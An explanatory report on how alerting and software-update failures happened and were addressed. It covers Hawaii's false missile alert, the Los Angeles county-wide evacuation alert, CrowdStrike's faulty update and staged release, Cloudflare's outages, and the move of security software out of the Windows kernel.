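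### Whether a second person would have stopped the alert

McGinnis told the senators that approval by a second officer would have prevented the false alert, because the sender was the only person who thought the attack was real. The evidence for this is fairly strong, since the other officers in the room had recognised the drill, but nothing required the sender to consult them before issuing the alert.

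The argument depends little on what the officer believed, which the FCC could not verify. A colleague who read the message carefully could also have caught the mistake if the officer had chosen the wrong menu item.

But the second officer might also have approved the alert by mistake. The other officers knew they were in a drill, so they may have expected a colleague to send a test message. The software used the same log-in for tests and live alerts and gave no special warning for live ones, so someone who only glanced at the screen could have mistaken the live alert for the test. The two-person rule therefore works much better if the software makes the difference obvious. The FCC recommended both changes and specified that the second person should check the content of the message.

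A second person is also less useful when both people rely on the same bad information. If the recording in Hawaii had left out the word "exercise", two officers might well have believed it. To catch the error, someone would have had to check with a separate source, such as the military command that would report a real launch. Two reviewers of an AI agent's actions could likewise miss an error if both saw only the agent's own account.

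#### The cost of waiting

In a real missile attack, Hawaii would have little time to check an alert before sending it. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) estimates that a North Korean missile would arrive about 20 minutes after launch. The military would notify the state after about five minutes, leaving 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public.

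If a second officer in the same room took 30 seconds to read and approve the message, people would lose about 4% of a 12-minute warning. Some might fail to reach shelter because of the delay, but it seems acceptable given the harm a false alert can do. A separate call to the military could take much longer. Hawaii staffs its warning centre around the clock, so it can usually find a second officer quickly, but a small county with one person on duty at night might have to wake someone up while a fire spreads.

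The FCC recommended a two-person rule only for missile alerts, other alerts affecting a large share of the population, and tests. Requiring a second person for the largest alerts would have delayed very few messages. Between April 2012 and January 2018, agencies sent 34,845 alerts to mobile phones, according to DHS OIG, and all but 716 concerned weather or child abductions. Those 716 amount to about ten a month nationwide, and many were local.

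### Which changes became law

The FCC's final report of April 2018 made 11 recommendations to state and local agencies. Besides approval by a second person, it advised them to plan how they would use social media, and to send any correction through the same systems that had carried the false alert. No agency has to follow this advice. The binding changes came from later orders and two defence acts:

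| Measure | Main provisions on false alerts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| FCC order, July 2018 | Reports within 24 hours; checks on signatures and times; conditions for public tests | Broadcasters and cable companies |
| Section 1756 of the defence act for fiscal 2020 | Minimum requirements for originators; federal responsibility for missile alerts | FEMA, and originators through their agreements with it |
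| Section 9201 of the defence act for fiscal 2021, with an FCC order of June 2021 | A way for governments to report false alerts; annual review of state plans | Mainly the FCC and state planning committees |

#### The FCC's orders of 2018 and 2021

The 2018 order requires a broadcaster to e-mail the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that it has transmitted a false alert (Federal Register, 2018). This rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026. The reports help the FCC find recurring faults, but a report the next day comes too late to reassure the public. The broadcaster may also know less about the mistake than the office that sent the alert.

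Broadcasters must also block three kinds of message:

- alerts with an invalid digital signature, a code that shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it
- alerts that have already expired
- alerts dated more than 15 minutes in the future

These checks can stop forged or outdated messages, but they would not have stopped Hawaii's false alert, which was current and came from an authorised agency. The order also did not require senders to sign their alerts. Broadcasters had to reject a message with an invalid signature but could accept one with no signature.

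The order also removed the need for an FCC waiver to test the system in public using the codes for real emergencies. The organiser must tell the public beforehand that there is no emergency, coordinate with broadcasters and emergency services, and state in the message that it is a test. An originator may hold two such tests a year. These conditions would not have applied to Hawaii's drill, because the agency never meant the public to hear it.

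In 2021, Congress told the FCC to let FEMA and state, local and tribal governments report false alerts as well. The FCC did so in its order *Emergency Alert System, Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2021), which covers alerts to phones as well as broadcasts. The reporting provisions took effect in 2022. The order also requires each state's planning committee to meet and update its alerting plan every year. Phone users already could not opt out of alerts from the President, and the order extends that rule to alerts from the head of FEMA.

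#### FEMA's requirements and missile alerts

Section 1756, set out in the U.S. Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020), goes further because it concerns the offices that write alerts. Congress gave FEMA one year from 20 December 2019 to develop minimum requirements for state, tribal and local governments that use IPAWS. These must cover annual training, safe testing, steps to prevent false alerts and what to tell the public after one. FEMA must also set up a process for certifying alert software, and any new agreement with an alert originator must comply with the requirements.

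Congress required FEMA to set protocols for "the initiation, or prohibition on the initiation, of alerts" by a single individual, but left FEMA to decide whether to adopt a two-person rule. FEMA could comply by banning alerts sent by one person or by explaining when one person may send them.

No federal rule appears to require a second person to approve a state or local alert. The FCC only recommended a second approval, and Congress left the decision to FEMA. Hawaii adopted its own requirement, but another state could still let one officer alert everyone within its borders.

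Congress made a more basic change for missile alerts. Since April 2020, the authority to send them has rested "primarily with the Federal Government". The homeland security secretary could delegate it back to a state, but only after reporting to Congress by mid-June 2020 that a federal alert was not feasible or would harm national security. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii argued for the change on the grounds that federal officials would be the first to know of an attack, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

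This removes a step in a real attack, because the military no longer has to tell a state officer, who then decides what to send. Hawaii's error occurred at that step. But a federal office can also mistake a drill for a real attack, and its false alert could reach more than one state. The law refers to verifying a missile threat before the President activates the system, but doesn't specify how many people must agree.

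FEMA must report to Congress within 15 days when a state or local official sends a false alert. The law does not define "false alert", so it is unclear whether the term covers a true warning sent to the wrong people, as happened in Los Angeles.

### The Los Angeles evacuation alert, January 2025

On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, county officials sent an evacuation warning meant only for people near the Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley. The warning went to phones across the whole county, which has about 10 million residents, at 3:56 p.m.

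The staff had selected the right area. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) explained that commanders at a fire choose from standard zones on a shared map. A county representative relays the request to the emergency centre, where staff select the same zones in alert software made by Genasys. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) concluded that the software had failed to upload the outline of the area to IPAWS and had not warned anyone that it was missing. Without the outline, the alert applied to the entire county.

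Nobody seems to have established exactly why the outline was lost. Genasys believed a network disruption caused the loss. The county wrote that Genasys had traced the fault to one version of the program's user interface but could not reproduce it.

#### Whether the earlier reforms would have helped

A second officer would almost certainly have approved this alert, because the warning was correct for the people it was meant to reach and the county knew of nothing on the screen that revealed the error before the message went out. A digital signature would not have helped, because the message came from an authorised sender. The FCC's limit of a tenth of a mile would not have helped either, since it controls how closely carriers follow the area in the message, and the carriers received a message for the whole county.

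The most relevant reform was the software certification that Congress ordered in 2019. A certifier could interrupt the network connection during a test and check whether the software still sent the alert. But Garcia's office found that, more than five years later, FEMA had not fully implemented its certification programmes for users and software.

Genasys has since added a message that warns users when an alert will go to the whole county. This warning is better than Hawaii's prompt, because a user who has selected only a few zones would be surprised to read that the alert will reach 10 million people.

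Even so, the warning works only if the software checks the final version of the message. If the outline disappears after the user clicks "send", a check on the user's screen comes too early, just as Knight Capital's checks came before the router that multiplied its orders. In a safer design, IPAWS would send back the area it had received and wait for the originator to confirm it. FEMA could do this without knowing anything about the fire. The extra step would delay the alert by a few seconds, and staff who saw the message every day might start to confirm it without reading it.

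#### Cancelling and correcting the alert

Los Angeles County cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. Hawaii had taken 5 minutes to cancel its alert and 38 minutes to send a correction. The improvement is encouraging, but it can't be credited to the reforms because the agencies and emergencies were very different. Twenty minutes is still a long time for a message that staff could prepare in advance.

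The wording made the delay worse. According to Garcia's office, the original warning was vague about where it applied, so people who received it by mistake could not easily tell that they were safe. Naming the place in the text is a simple safeguard that still works when the targeting fails. The county told Congress that it does name locations in its alerts, and that it has added the date and time to its templates.

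Some phones kept receiving old alerts after they were cancelled, in some cases for days. The county first heard that mobile phone towers were sending out stored messages as their power returned. Garcia's office later rejected this explanation and blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a unique identifier for each message, which would let a phone recognise an alert it had already shown. A second mistaken message meant for the Kenneth Fire area went out the next day, according to the Long Beach Post (2025).

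From 10 January, the county asked the state to send its alerts. County staff chose the area and wording, and the state's warning centre sent the message from its own software once the county had confirmed the details. This added a second set of people and a different program, so it protected against more kinds of error than having a second officer check the same screen. It also added a step while fires were still burning. The county went back to using Genasys on 30 January, after tests.

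#### What the investigations covered

Garcia's report relied on answers from Genasys, the county, FEMA and the FCC, so its account of the technical cause came largely from the company whose software had failed. Genasys responded that the inquiry had overlooked how much its software had sped up evacuation notices. The county's letter gives this claim some support. Before the county used zone maps, its staff had to draw each area by hand and move files between systems, which was slow and prone to mistakes.

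The county had also hired a consulting firm, the McChrystal Group, to review its response to the fires. The firm's 130-page report mentions neither the county-wide alert nor the investigation into it, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, which is a strange omission from a review of alerts and evacuations. The consultants did find that the county's emergency office had too few staff and that its policies were unclear about who was responsible for issuing evacuation warnings. Such an office would struggle to provide a second approver during a disaster.

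### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In August 2025 the FCC began what it called a ground-up review of public alerting. The first binding result, *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), came on 25 June 2026. The FCC adopted cybersecurity requirements to stop criminals and foreign governments from hijacking broadcast alerts, and dropped broader security proposals from 2022. The review did not cover IPAWS because it belongs to FEMA.

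The FCC put forward several other changes only as proposals:

- Broadcasters would have to authenticate every alert before transmitting it.
- Each alert would carry a universal identification number, so that equipment could block duplicates.
- Carriers would keep sending an alert to people who enter the area until the emergency ends.
- The FCC would remove outdated exceptions to the rule on accurate targeting.

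The identification number addresses one of the causes Garcia's office gave for the repeated alerts in Los Angeles. Authentication would close the gap that the 2018 order left for unsigned messages. Digital Alert Systems (2026), which makes alerting equipment for broadcasters, discussed making valid signatures compulsory in its September comments. But none of these four proposals would have stopped the original alert in Hawaii or Los Angeles, because both times an authorised office sent the message and the networks delivered it as instructed.

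Carriers also have until December 2026 to include links to maps that show people where they are in relation to an emergency. Such a map could reassure someone outside the danger area. It would be much less useful after a fault like the one in Los Angeles, unless it took the danger area from a source other than the faulty alert.

FEMA and the states still hold most of the power to change how alerts are written. In 2024, FEMA presented IPAWS users with its standards for certifying software, which draw on existing federal security guidelines. Congress's deadline for the minimum requirements passed in December 2020. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed FEMA's progress on Congress's instructions as something lawmakers might want to examine.

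## Releasing security updates in stages after the CrowdStrike outage

A state's alert has to pass through FEMA's gateway before it reaches any phone, but CrowdStrike sent its updates straight to its customers' computers. After the outage of 19 July 2024, the main repairs therefore came from CrowdStrike itself and from Microsoft, whose operating system crashed.

### How the faulty file passed its tests

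The fault dates from February 2024, five months before the outage, when CrowdStrike released a version of its sensor that could look for attacks on the channels that programs on one computer use to exchange data. To recognise such an attack, the sensor compares activity on the computer with patterns in a data file. According to CrowdStrike's root cause report, the definition of these patterns had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

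The missing value did no harm for months. A field in a pattern can hold a wildcard, which matches any value, so the sensor doesn't need to look the value up. All 12 automated test cases that CrowdStrike's developers ran had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the first four patterns the company sent to customers, in March and April.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, and one of them named a specific value for the 21st field. The failure then unfolded in four steps:

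1. A program called the Content Validator compared the file with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it.
2. Sensors downloaded the file and loaded it.
3. When Windows next notified the sensor of activity on one of those channels, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20.
4. The sensor read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The sensor could have prevented the crash by checking the length of the list before reading from it. In its first review, CrowdStrike said it had released the file because of a stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases. None of these was evidence about the 21st field, because the stress test and earlier releases had never used it and the validator relied on the mistaken definition.

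### Why data files skipped the stages

CrowdStrike released program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It did not stage data files because they described newly discovered attacks. Senior vice president Adam Meyers told Congress that the company sent out 10 to 12 of these data updates a day, each to all customers in one session, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

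CrowdStrike also stressed that these files contained configuration data and were "not code or a kernel driver". That is true, but data can determine what code does, and on 19 July such data made working code fail.

The distinction between code and data also left gaps in other safeguards. Microsoft certifies each new version of the sensor after tests that use the data files current at the time, so those tests could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote later. Customers who kept their sensors on an older version still received new data files at once.

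### What CrowdStrike changed

The root cause report lists six findings, five of which concern checks and tests. CrowdStrike corrected the number of values to 21 and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. Its build software now checks that the number of values supplied matches the number expected, and its tests put a specific value in every field. The company also began testing every new pattern before release, instead of only the first. It made the first repairs within about a week of the outage and expected to finish the last by 19 August.

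These changes make another miscount very unlikely, and the wider testing should catch some other faults. The sixth change, staged release, protects against faults that nobody has thought to test for. CrowdStrike now sends a new data file to a small trial group of machines and then to successively larger groups, which it calls rings. After each step, the company waits and studies data from the machines. It withdraws the file if it finds crashes, a surge of false alarms or poor performance.

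Customers also gained control over when and where they receive data files. A hospital can wait while others try a file first, but if every customer waited, CrowdStrike would learn little from the early rings.

### How many computers staged release would have saved

A first stage of 1% would have limited the crashes to about 85,000 only if the next group had waited until those crashes showed. Suppose CrowdStrike had released the file to 1%, then 10%, 50% and 100% of the machines, and had still needed 78 minutes to withdraw it:

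| Wait between stages | Share reached within 78 minutes | Computers crashed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.5 million |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 4.25 million |
| 60 minutes | 10% | 850,000 |
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |

A staged release with short waits between stages could still have crashed more than four million computers. Each wait has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem and stop the release. Staff might take longer to notice when only 1% of customers are complaining, so the company needs automatic monitoring.

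A crashed computer may be unable to report its own crash, so the monitoring has to look for machines that stop reporting. It also has to track the trial group separately. A 1% loss across all of CrowdStrike's sensors could look like normal weekly variation, but the same fault would be obvious in the trial group, where most of the machines would stop reporting within a short time.

The trial group also has to resemble the machines that get the update later. Microsoft's David Weston told the trade publication CRN that vendors need the right mix of machines so that they don't make false assumptions about location or hardware. Software versions matter too, because a trial group whose sensors were all older than the February version would have shown nothing wrong on 19 July.

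### What a delay costs during an attack

With two-hour waits, half the machines would receive each file six hours late. The average delay would be:

(9% × 2 hours) + (40% × 4 hours) + (50% × 6 hours) ≈ 4.8 hours

Security companies argue that even a few hours' delay in releasing an update matters. Meyers (2024) wrote in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that CrowdStrike was built on the "OODA loop", a military method (observe, orient, decide, act) whose steps the defender has to complete faster than the attacker. He added that attackers are moving more quickly from entering a network to spreading through it and achieving their aim, such as stealing data. He also compared CrowdStrike's customers to a population with "community immunity", in which an attack thwarted at one customer helps to protect the others. On this view, each hour's delay gives attackers another hour to use a known technique against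 customers who could already have been protected.

The argument is convincing for an attack that is already spreading, but not for the file released on 19 July. According to CrowdStrike's first review, that file was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques, which could surely have waited a few hours. Meyers also told Congress that the company had introduced rings without compromising its ability to protect customers. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, most files hadn't needed to go out as fast as they did.

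A rough calculation gives a sense of the balance. At 11 files a day, CrowdStrike would send about 40,000 in ten years, and Meyers testified that the company had gone a decade without a similar incident. If staged release prevents one outage of this size in every 40,000 files, it saves:

8.4 million crashes ÷ 40,000 files ≈ 210 crashes per file

Staged release would then be worthwhile if delaying a typical file did less harm than crashing 210 computers. But one outage is weak evidence for a rate, and a single successful attack on a hospital could easily do more harm than those crashes. It is probably sensible to vary the schedule, waiting several hours for routine files and much less for a file that blocks an attack under way. Even an urgent file could go to a trial group for a few minutes first, since the faulty CrowdStrike file crashed machines soon after they loaded it.

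### The House hearing of 24 September 2024

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security questioned Meyers two months after the outage. The committee had first asked CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, to testify, but the company sent Meyers, who led its work on tracking attackers.

The committee's chairman, Mark Green, asked who had decided to launch the update and whether AI had made the decision. Meyers replied that AI had played no part and that the release had followed a standard process. In the exchange the committee published, he did not name anyone who made the decision.

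Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the subcommittee, asked why the file had also hit federal agencies, including the FCC and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect other agencies from attack. Meyers answered that it went to every Windows machine that was online and running the affected sensor. CrowdStrike did not send the file to government computers later or test it separately for them.

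Mike Ezell cited a news report that CrowdStrike had given engineers two months for work that would normally take a year, and Meyers described the company's internships and training. Laurel Lee asked whether security software needed to run in the kernel at all, which is a separate dispute. When she also asked what CrowdStrike had changed besides staged release and testing, Meyers said, "That is the primary change that we've made."

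His more detailed written testimony listed staged release, validation, testing, customer control, extra checks in the sensor and two outside reviews. It described most of these as already in place, so the hearing mainly put on record changes that CrowdStrike had chosen to make. A hearing can embarrass a company into keeping its promises, but it doesn't legally require the company to keep them.

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, called the outage "a useful exercise" and a dress rehearsal for what China might do. The Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta Air Lines' treatment of stranded passengers. Neither response set a standard for how software companies should release updates.

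### New laws in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing rules to data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Data centres and service providers would also have to notify customers likely to have been harmed. The bill was not yet law in late November 2026, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

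Prompt reports can help customers recover, but CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, so a 24-hour reporting deadline would not have reduced the number of crashes. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026), a Commons committee considered an amendment to limit how many customers in one sector a managed service provider may serve. That would do more than a reporting deadline to limit the damage from a provider's mistake, whatever the cause. It would also force some customers to leave a provider they had chosen, whereas staged release limits the damage without doing so.

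The government's late amendments had a different aim. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) described new powers for ministers to restrict risky technology suppliers as attacks through suppliers increase. The CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, was caused by a trusted supplier's mistake.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to test and approve changes to their systems in a controlled way. It also lets EU authorities oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. A bank cannot easily approve a change that its supplier sends to every machine without asking, so the law gives banks a reason to demand control over when updates are installed, which CrowdStrike now offers.

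The Cyber Resilience Act applies directly to companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. The duty to report serious incidents starts in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027. The act requires manufacturers to distribute security updates without delay, which favours speed over caution. A release spread over a few hours could probably still comply, but the act doesn't require one.

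### Microsoft's conditions for security companies

Microsoft made gradual release an explicit condition for the companies whose security software runs on Windows. The process began on 10 September 2024, when Microsoft met with those companies and officials from the United States and Europe. The participants made no decisions, but they discussed how to release updates in stages and how to pause or reverse them, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024).

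By June 2025, Microsoft had written these practices into the terms of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership programme for security companies. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out the main conditions. Members must release updates gradually in rings, monitor the results, and test their plans for responding to incidents. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards.

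"If you can't meet the resiliency requirements, you can't be a partner," Weston said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. He added that a company outside the programme loses access to Microsoft's systems. In his other interview with CRN, he said dozens of vendors had met the requirements and some were taking longer.

This private rule has the advantages of covering competing companies in several countries and not requiring Microsoft to wait for a legislature. But Microsoft controls only who may join the programme. Members still send data files straight to their customers, so Microsoft can expel a company after a bad release but cannot stop the release itself. Expelling a company as large as CrowdStrike would also disrupt many of Microsoft's own customers, which makes the threat less believable.

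It is also hard for outsiders to judge how strictly Microsoft applies the conditions, because the programme's public criteria require members to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft sells a competing security product, Defender, so it has a commercial interest in how its rivals fare. According to its guidance, it does release Defender's monthly updates in stages, first to volunteers and then to between 10% and 100% of other users, though a monthly update is much easier to stage than a dozen files a day.

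### The same gap at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. The company estimates that about 20% of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 18 November 2025, 16 months after the CrowdStrike outage, Cloudflare sent a faulty data file to its whole network.

The file listed traits that help Cloudflare's software tell automated visitors from people. Cloudflare produced a new version every five minutes and sent it across its network, because attackers change their methods quickly. That morning, a change to database permissions made the file list many traits more than once. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software failed and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

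An automatic test detected trouble at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors, but Cloudflare (2025) did not restore most traffic until 14:30. Part of the delay came from the gradual release of the database change. Each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, and staff did not release these files in stages. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, and staff at first suspected an attack.

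Cloudflare had another outage 17 days later, while it was protecting customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Staff released the main change gradually and noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug in the code for switching off rules, which nobody had ever used on a rule of that type. According to Cloudflare (2025), the fault lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. The company had begun extending staged release after the November outage but had not finished.

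Cloudflare acknowledged in its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (December 2025), that it released code in stages but sent configuration changes everywhere at once. CrowdStrike had described the same gap in its own process in July 2024. Cloudflare wrote that instant release was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". One company's example can't show how common the gap was, but Cloudflare, another large security company, evidently still had it after CrowdStrike's very public failure.

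The repair work also caused an outage, on 20 February 2026. Engineers had automated the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. A request left out a value, and the server treated it as covering every customer's blocks. Tuber and Trumic reported in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (2026) that the program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in just over three hours.

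The program removed the blocks slowly enough that three-quarters of them were spared. But it had no automatic check between removals, so the damage grew until a person found the cause. Restoring the last blocks took more than four hours after that. Cloudflare planned an automatic breaker to halt changes that spread too fast or too widely.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the programme was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, and a system monitors the network's health and reverses changes that cause trouble. If the software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one. According to Cloudflare, the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. One Cloudflare service went through more than 50 staged releases in seven days, or about seven a day, not far below the rate at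 which CrowdStrike sent out its data files.

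## Whether security software should run in the Windows kernel

Staged release limits how many computers a bad update reaches, but the harm to each one depends partly on where the security software runs. CrowdStrike's sensor ran partly in the Windows kernel, and the outage revived an old argument about whether code from companies other than Microsoft belongs there.

### What kernel access provides, and what it costs

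Ordinary programs, such as web browsers, run in what Windows calls user mode. Each has its own memory and must ask Windows for access to files and hardware. The kernel and its drivers share memory and control the whole machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives four main reasons why security companies, including Microsoft itself, install kernel drivers:

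- **Visibility:** A driver can watch activity across the whole system and block it.
- **Early loading:** A driver can start before ordinary programs and catch malicious software that hides in the startup process.
- **Protection against tampering:** A driver is hard to switch off, even for an attacker with an administrator's rights.
- **Speed:** A driver can inspect heavy network traffic with less delay.

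Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows architecture, told Geller (2026) that a kernel driver can stop a new program before it does anything. Software in user mode is notified only after the program has started, which may be too late to block one that does its damage quickly.

The drawback is that Windows cannot contain a kernel fault. If a browser tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes the browser and everything else keeps running. If a driver does the same, it may already have damaged memory that the whole system relies on, so Windows stops the computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's driver loaded early, as Windows started, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

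### The case for staying in the kernel

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Congress in September 2024 that securing an operating system without kernel access would be "extremely difficult", according to The Stack. His main concern was tampering, since attackers who break into a system often try to disable its security tools first. Independent experts share this concern. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, told Geller that a security program in user mode is on the same level as the malware it is trying to stop, so each can attack the other.

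CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* gives more detailed reasons for running security software in the kernel. Some ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can write to the disk in a way that appears only as paging, the routine movement of data between memory and disk. A user-mode program has difficulty checking this because Windows may have moved part of that program to the disk too. CrowdStrike also pointed out that faults in some user-mode services can crash a machine, so moving software out of the kernel does not by itself make it safe.

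These are good reasons to keep some code in the kernel, but they don't show that CrowdStrike needed as much there as it had. The company wrote that, for simplicity, it shipped the same kernel-level sensor on every version of Windows it supported, back to Windows 7. Newer versions of Windows could do some of the same work in user mode. CrowdStrike also said it already relied on user-mode methods on Apple's macOS and on Linux, and would welcome the same on Windows. This makes it hard to accept lawyer Michael McLaughlin's view, quoted in InformationWeek's *What Did We Learn From CrowdStrike's Congressional Hearing?*, that CrowdStrike "can't function" outside the kernel.

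### Apple's restrictions and smaller drivers

Critics of kernel access often point to Apple, which closed the macOS kernel to outside developers in 2020. Mac security products now receive reports of system activity through an interface that Apple provides. One developer, Patrick Wardle, said many had to rewrite their security software because of the change, according to Silicon UK. Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security company Tenable, still thought Apple had struck a "much healthier balance" by forcing developers to maintain good practices.

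CrowdStrike and its competitors still sell security products for Macs, which suggests that Apple's design works. The outage is little evidence either way, because CrowdStrike sent the faulty file only to Windows machines. Microsoft would find the design harder to adopt than Apple did, because Windows supports old software for much longer.

A less drastic option is to keep a small driver in the kernel and move everything else out. Microsoft recommended this design a week after the outage. The driver would only collect information and block harmful actions, while a user-mode program managed updates and read the data files. Microsoft had already moved some of its own risky code out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files.

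CrowdStrike's sensor loaded four drivers, one of which read the frequent data updates. With a smaller driver, the faulty file would probably have crashed a user-mode program and left Windows running. But Microsoft had not given security companies user-mode substitutes for everything they did in the kernel. David Plummer, a former Windows developer quoted by Computer Weekly, thought Microsoft could bear some responsibility for that.

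### What Microsoft promised Europe in 2009

Microsoft's Defender competes with the security products that Microsoft would move out of the kernel. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said he could accept a locked kernel but feared that Microsoft would lock it "for everyone else" and keep privileged access for its own product. TechYes' *Microsoft windows security kernel access features crowdstrike* quotes Prince as urging regulators to pay attention. Cloudflare also sells security services, but his worry is reasonable. Security companies and European regulators objected in 2006 when Microsoft tried to restrict the kernel in Windows Vista.

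*Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown* reports that, after the outage, an unnamed Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally restrict access to Windows as Apple had done with macOS. He attributed this to Microsoft's 2009 promise to the European Commission to give security companies the same access it had itself.

Microsoft (2009) made the promise in a public undertaking on 16 December of that year. Under paragraph 42, Microsoft must document any Windows APIs (application programming interfaces, which programs use to request services from each other) that its own security products call on, and make them available to other companies' security products. If publishing an API would create a security risk, Microsoft may instead share it privately with security companies, on fair terms and without charging royalties.

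The undertaking requires equal treatment and does not mention the kernel, so whether Microsoft must provide kernel access depends on what its own products use. As long as Defender used kernel interfaces, Microsoft had to offer them to competitors. If Microsoft had moved Defender to user-mode interfaces and opened those to everyone, paragraph 42 would not have required it to keep the kernel open.

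The spokesman was therefore right that Microsoft could not shut competitors out of the kernel while keeping access for Defender. But Microsoft could have followed Apple's approach, in which outside developers use an interface built for them, as long as Defender used the same interface.

Microsoft could also have left the undertaking more easily than the spokesman implied. It could end the undertaking after ten years with a year's notice, so it could have been free of the commitment from December 2019, more than four years before the outage. The undertaking was not part of the legally binding decision on web browsers that the Commission adopted the same day, according to European Sources Online's *Brussels to rule on Microsoft deal*.

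The European Commission rejected blame for the outage, saying Microsoft was free to choose its business model and adapt its security within competition law, according to Windows Report's *The European Commission doesn't see itself responsible for Microsoft's IT outage*. Stieffatre's *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout* reports that a spokesperson also said Microsoft had never raised security concerns with the Commission, before or after the outage.

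The Commission also argued that competition makes computer systems more resilient, because a failure at one supplier does not affect every customer. CrowdStrike's file crashed fewer than 1% of Windows machines, which supports this argument. A similar mistake by a company that protected every Windows machine could have crashed about a hundred times as many.

### The new platform outside the kernel

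Microsoft's replacement for much of this kernel code is the Windows endpoint security platform. SecurityWeek reported that some partners were due to receive a private preview in July 2025. In March 2026, Geller reported that the project was still at an early stage and that customers might wait years for results, but Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November that the platform was generally available on Windows 11.

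The platform splits the work between Microsoft and the security company:

1. The company's program runs in user mode and gives Windows a set of rules about what to watch and what to block.
2. Microsoft's own kernel driver applies the rules to activity on the computer.
3. The driver reports matching events to the company's program and blocks those that the rules forbid.

This answers much of Yosifovich's objection about timing, because the rules run inside the kernel even though the company's code does not. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), an analysis by an independent researcher who reverse-engineered the driver, found that the driver can block new programs and changes to files or the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The driver handles 45 types of event, including activity on the channels programs use to communicate, which CrowdStrike's faulty file was meant to monitor.

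To help prevent tampering, the driver accepts rules only from a program that has the right credentials and runs as a protected process, which Windows shields from interference. Microsoft wrote the driver in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors like the one in CrowdStrike's sensor.

### Who is using it, and what stays in the kernel

Eight companies have announced products that will use the platform:

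| Company | Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| ESET | Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Defender | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix | Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
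| TrendAI | Vision One | First half of 2027 |

In early December 2026, most customers of these companies still depend on the older design. Microsoft has offered an alternative to kernel drivers but has not banned them. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the coming products as only a partial transition. CrowdStrike said the platform would "augment" its kernel-level protection, although, according to Futurum's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, it had outlined a redesigned sensor with less kernel code that September.

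Security companies have practical reasons to keep some drivers. The first release covers files, programs, the registry and the Object Manager, which keeps track of the resources that programs use. Microsoft's list does not include network traffic, which many security products inspect through a driver. Companies with customers on older versions of Windows will also need their old code for some time. Tony Anscombe of ESET expected some products to run partly in the kernel and partly outside it.

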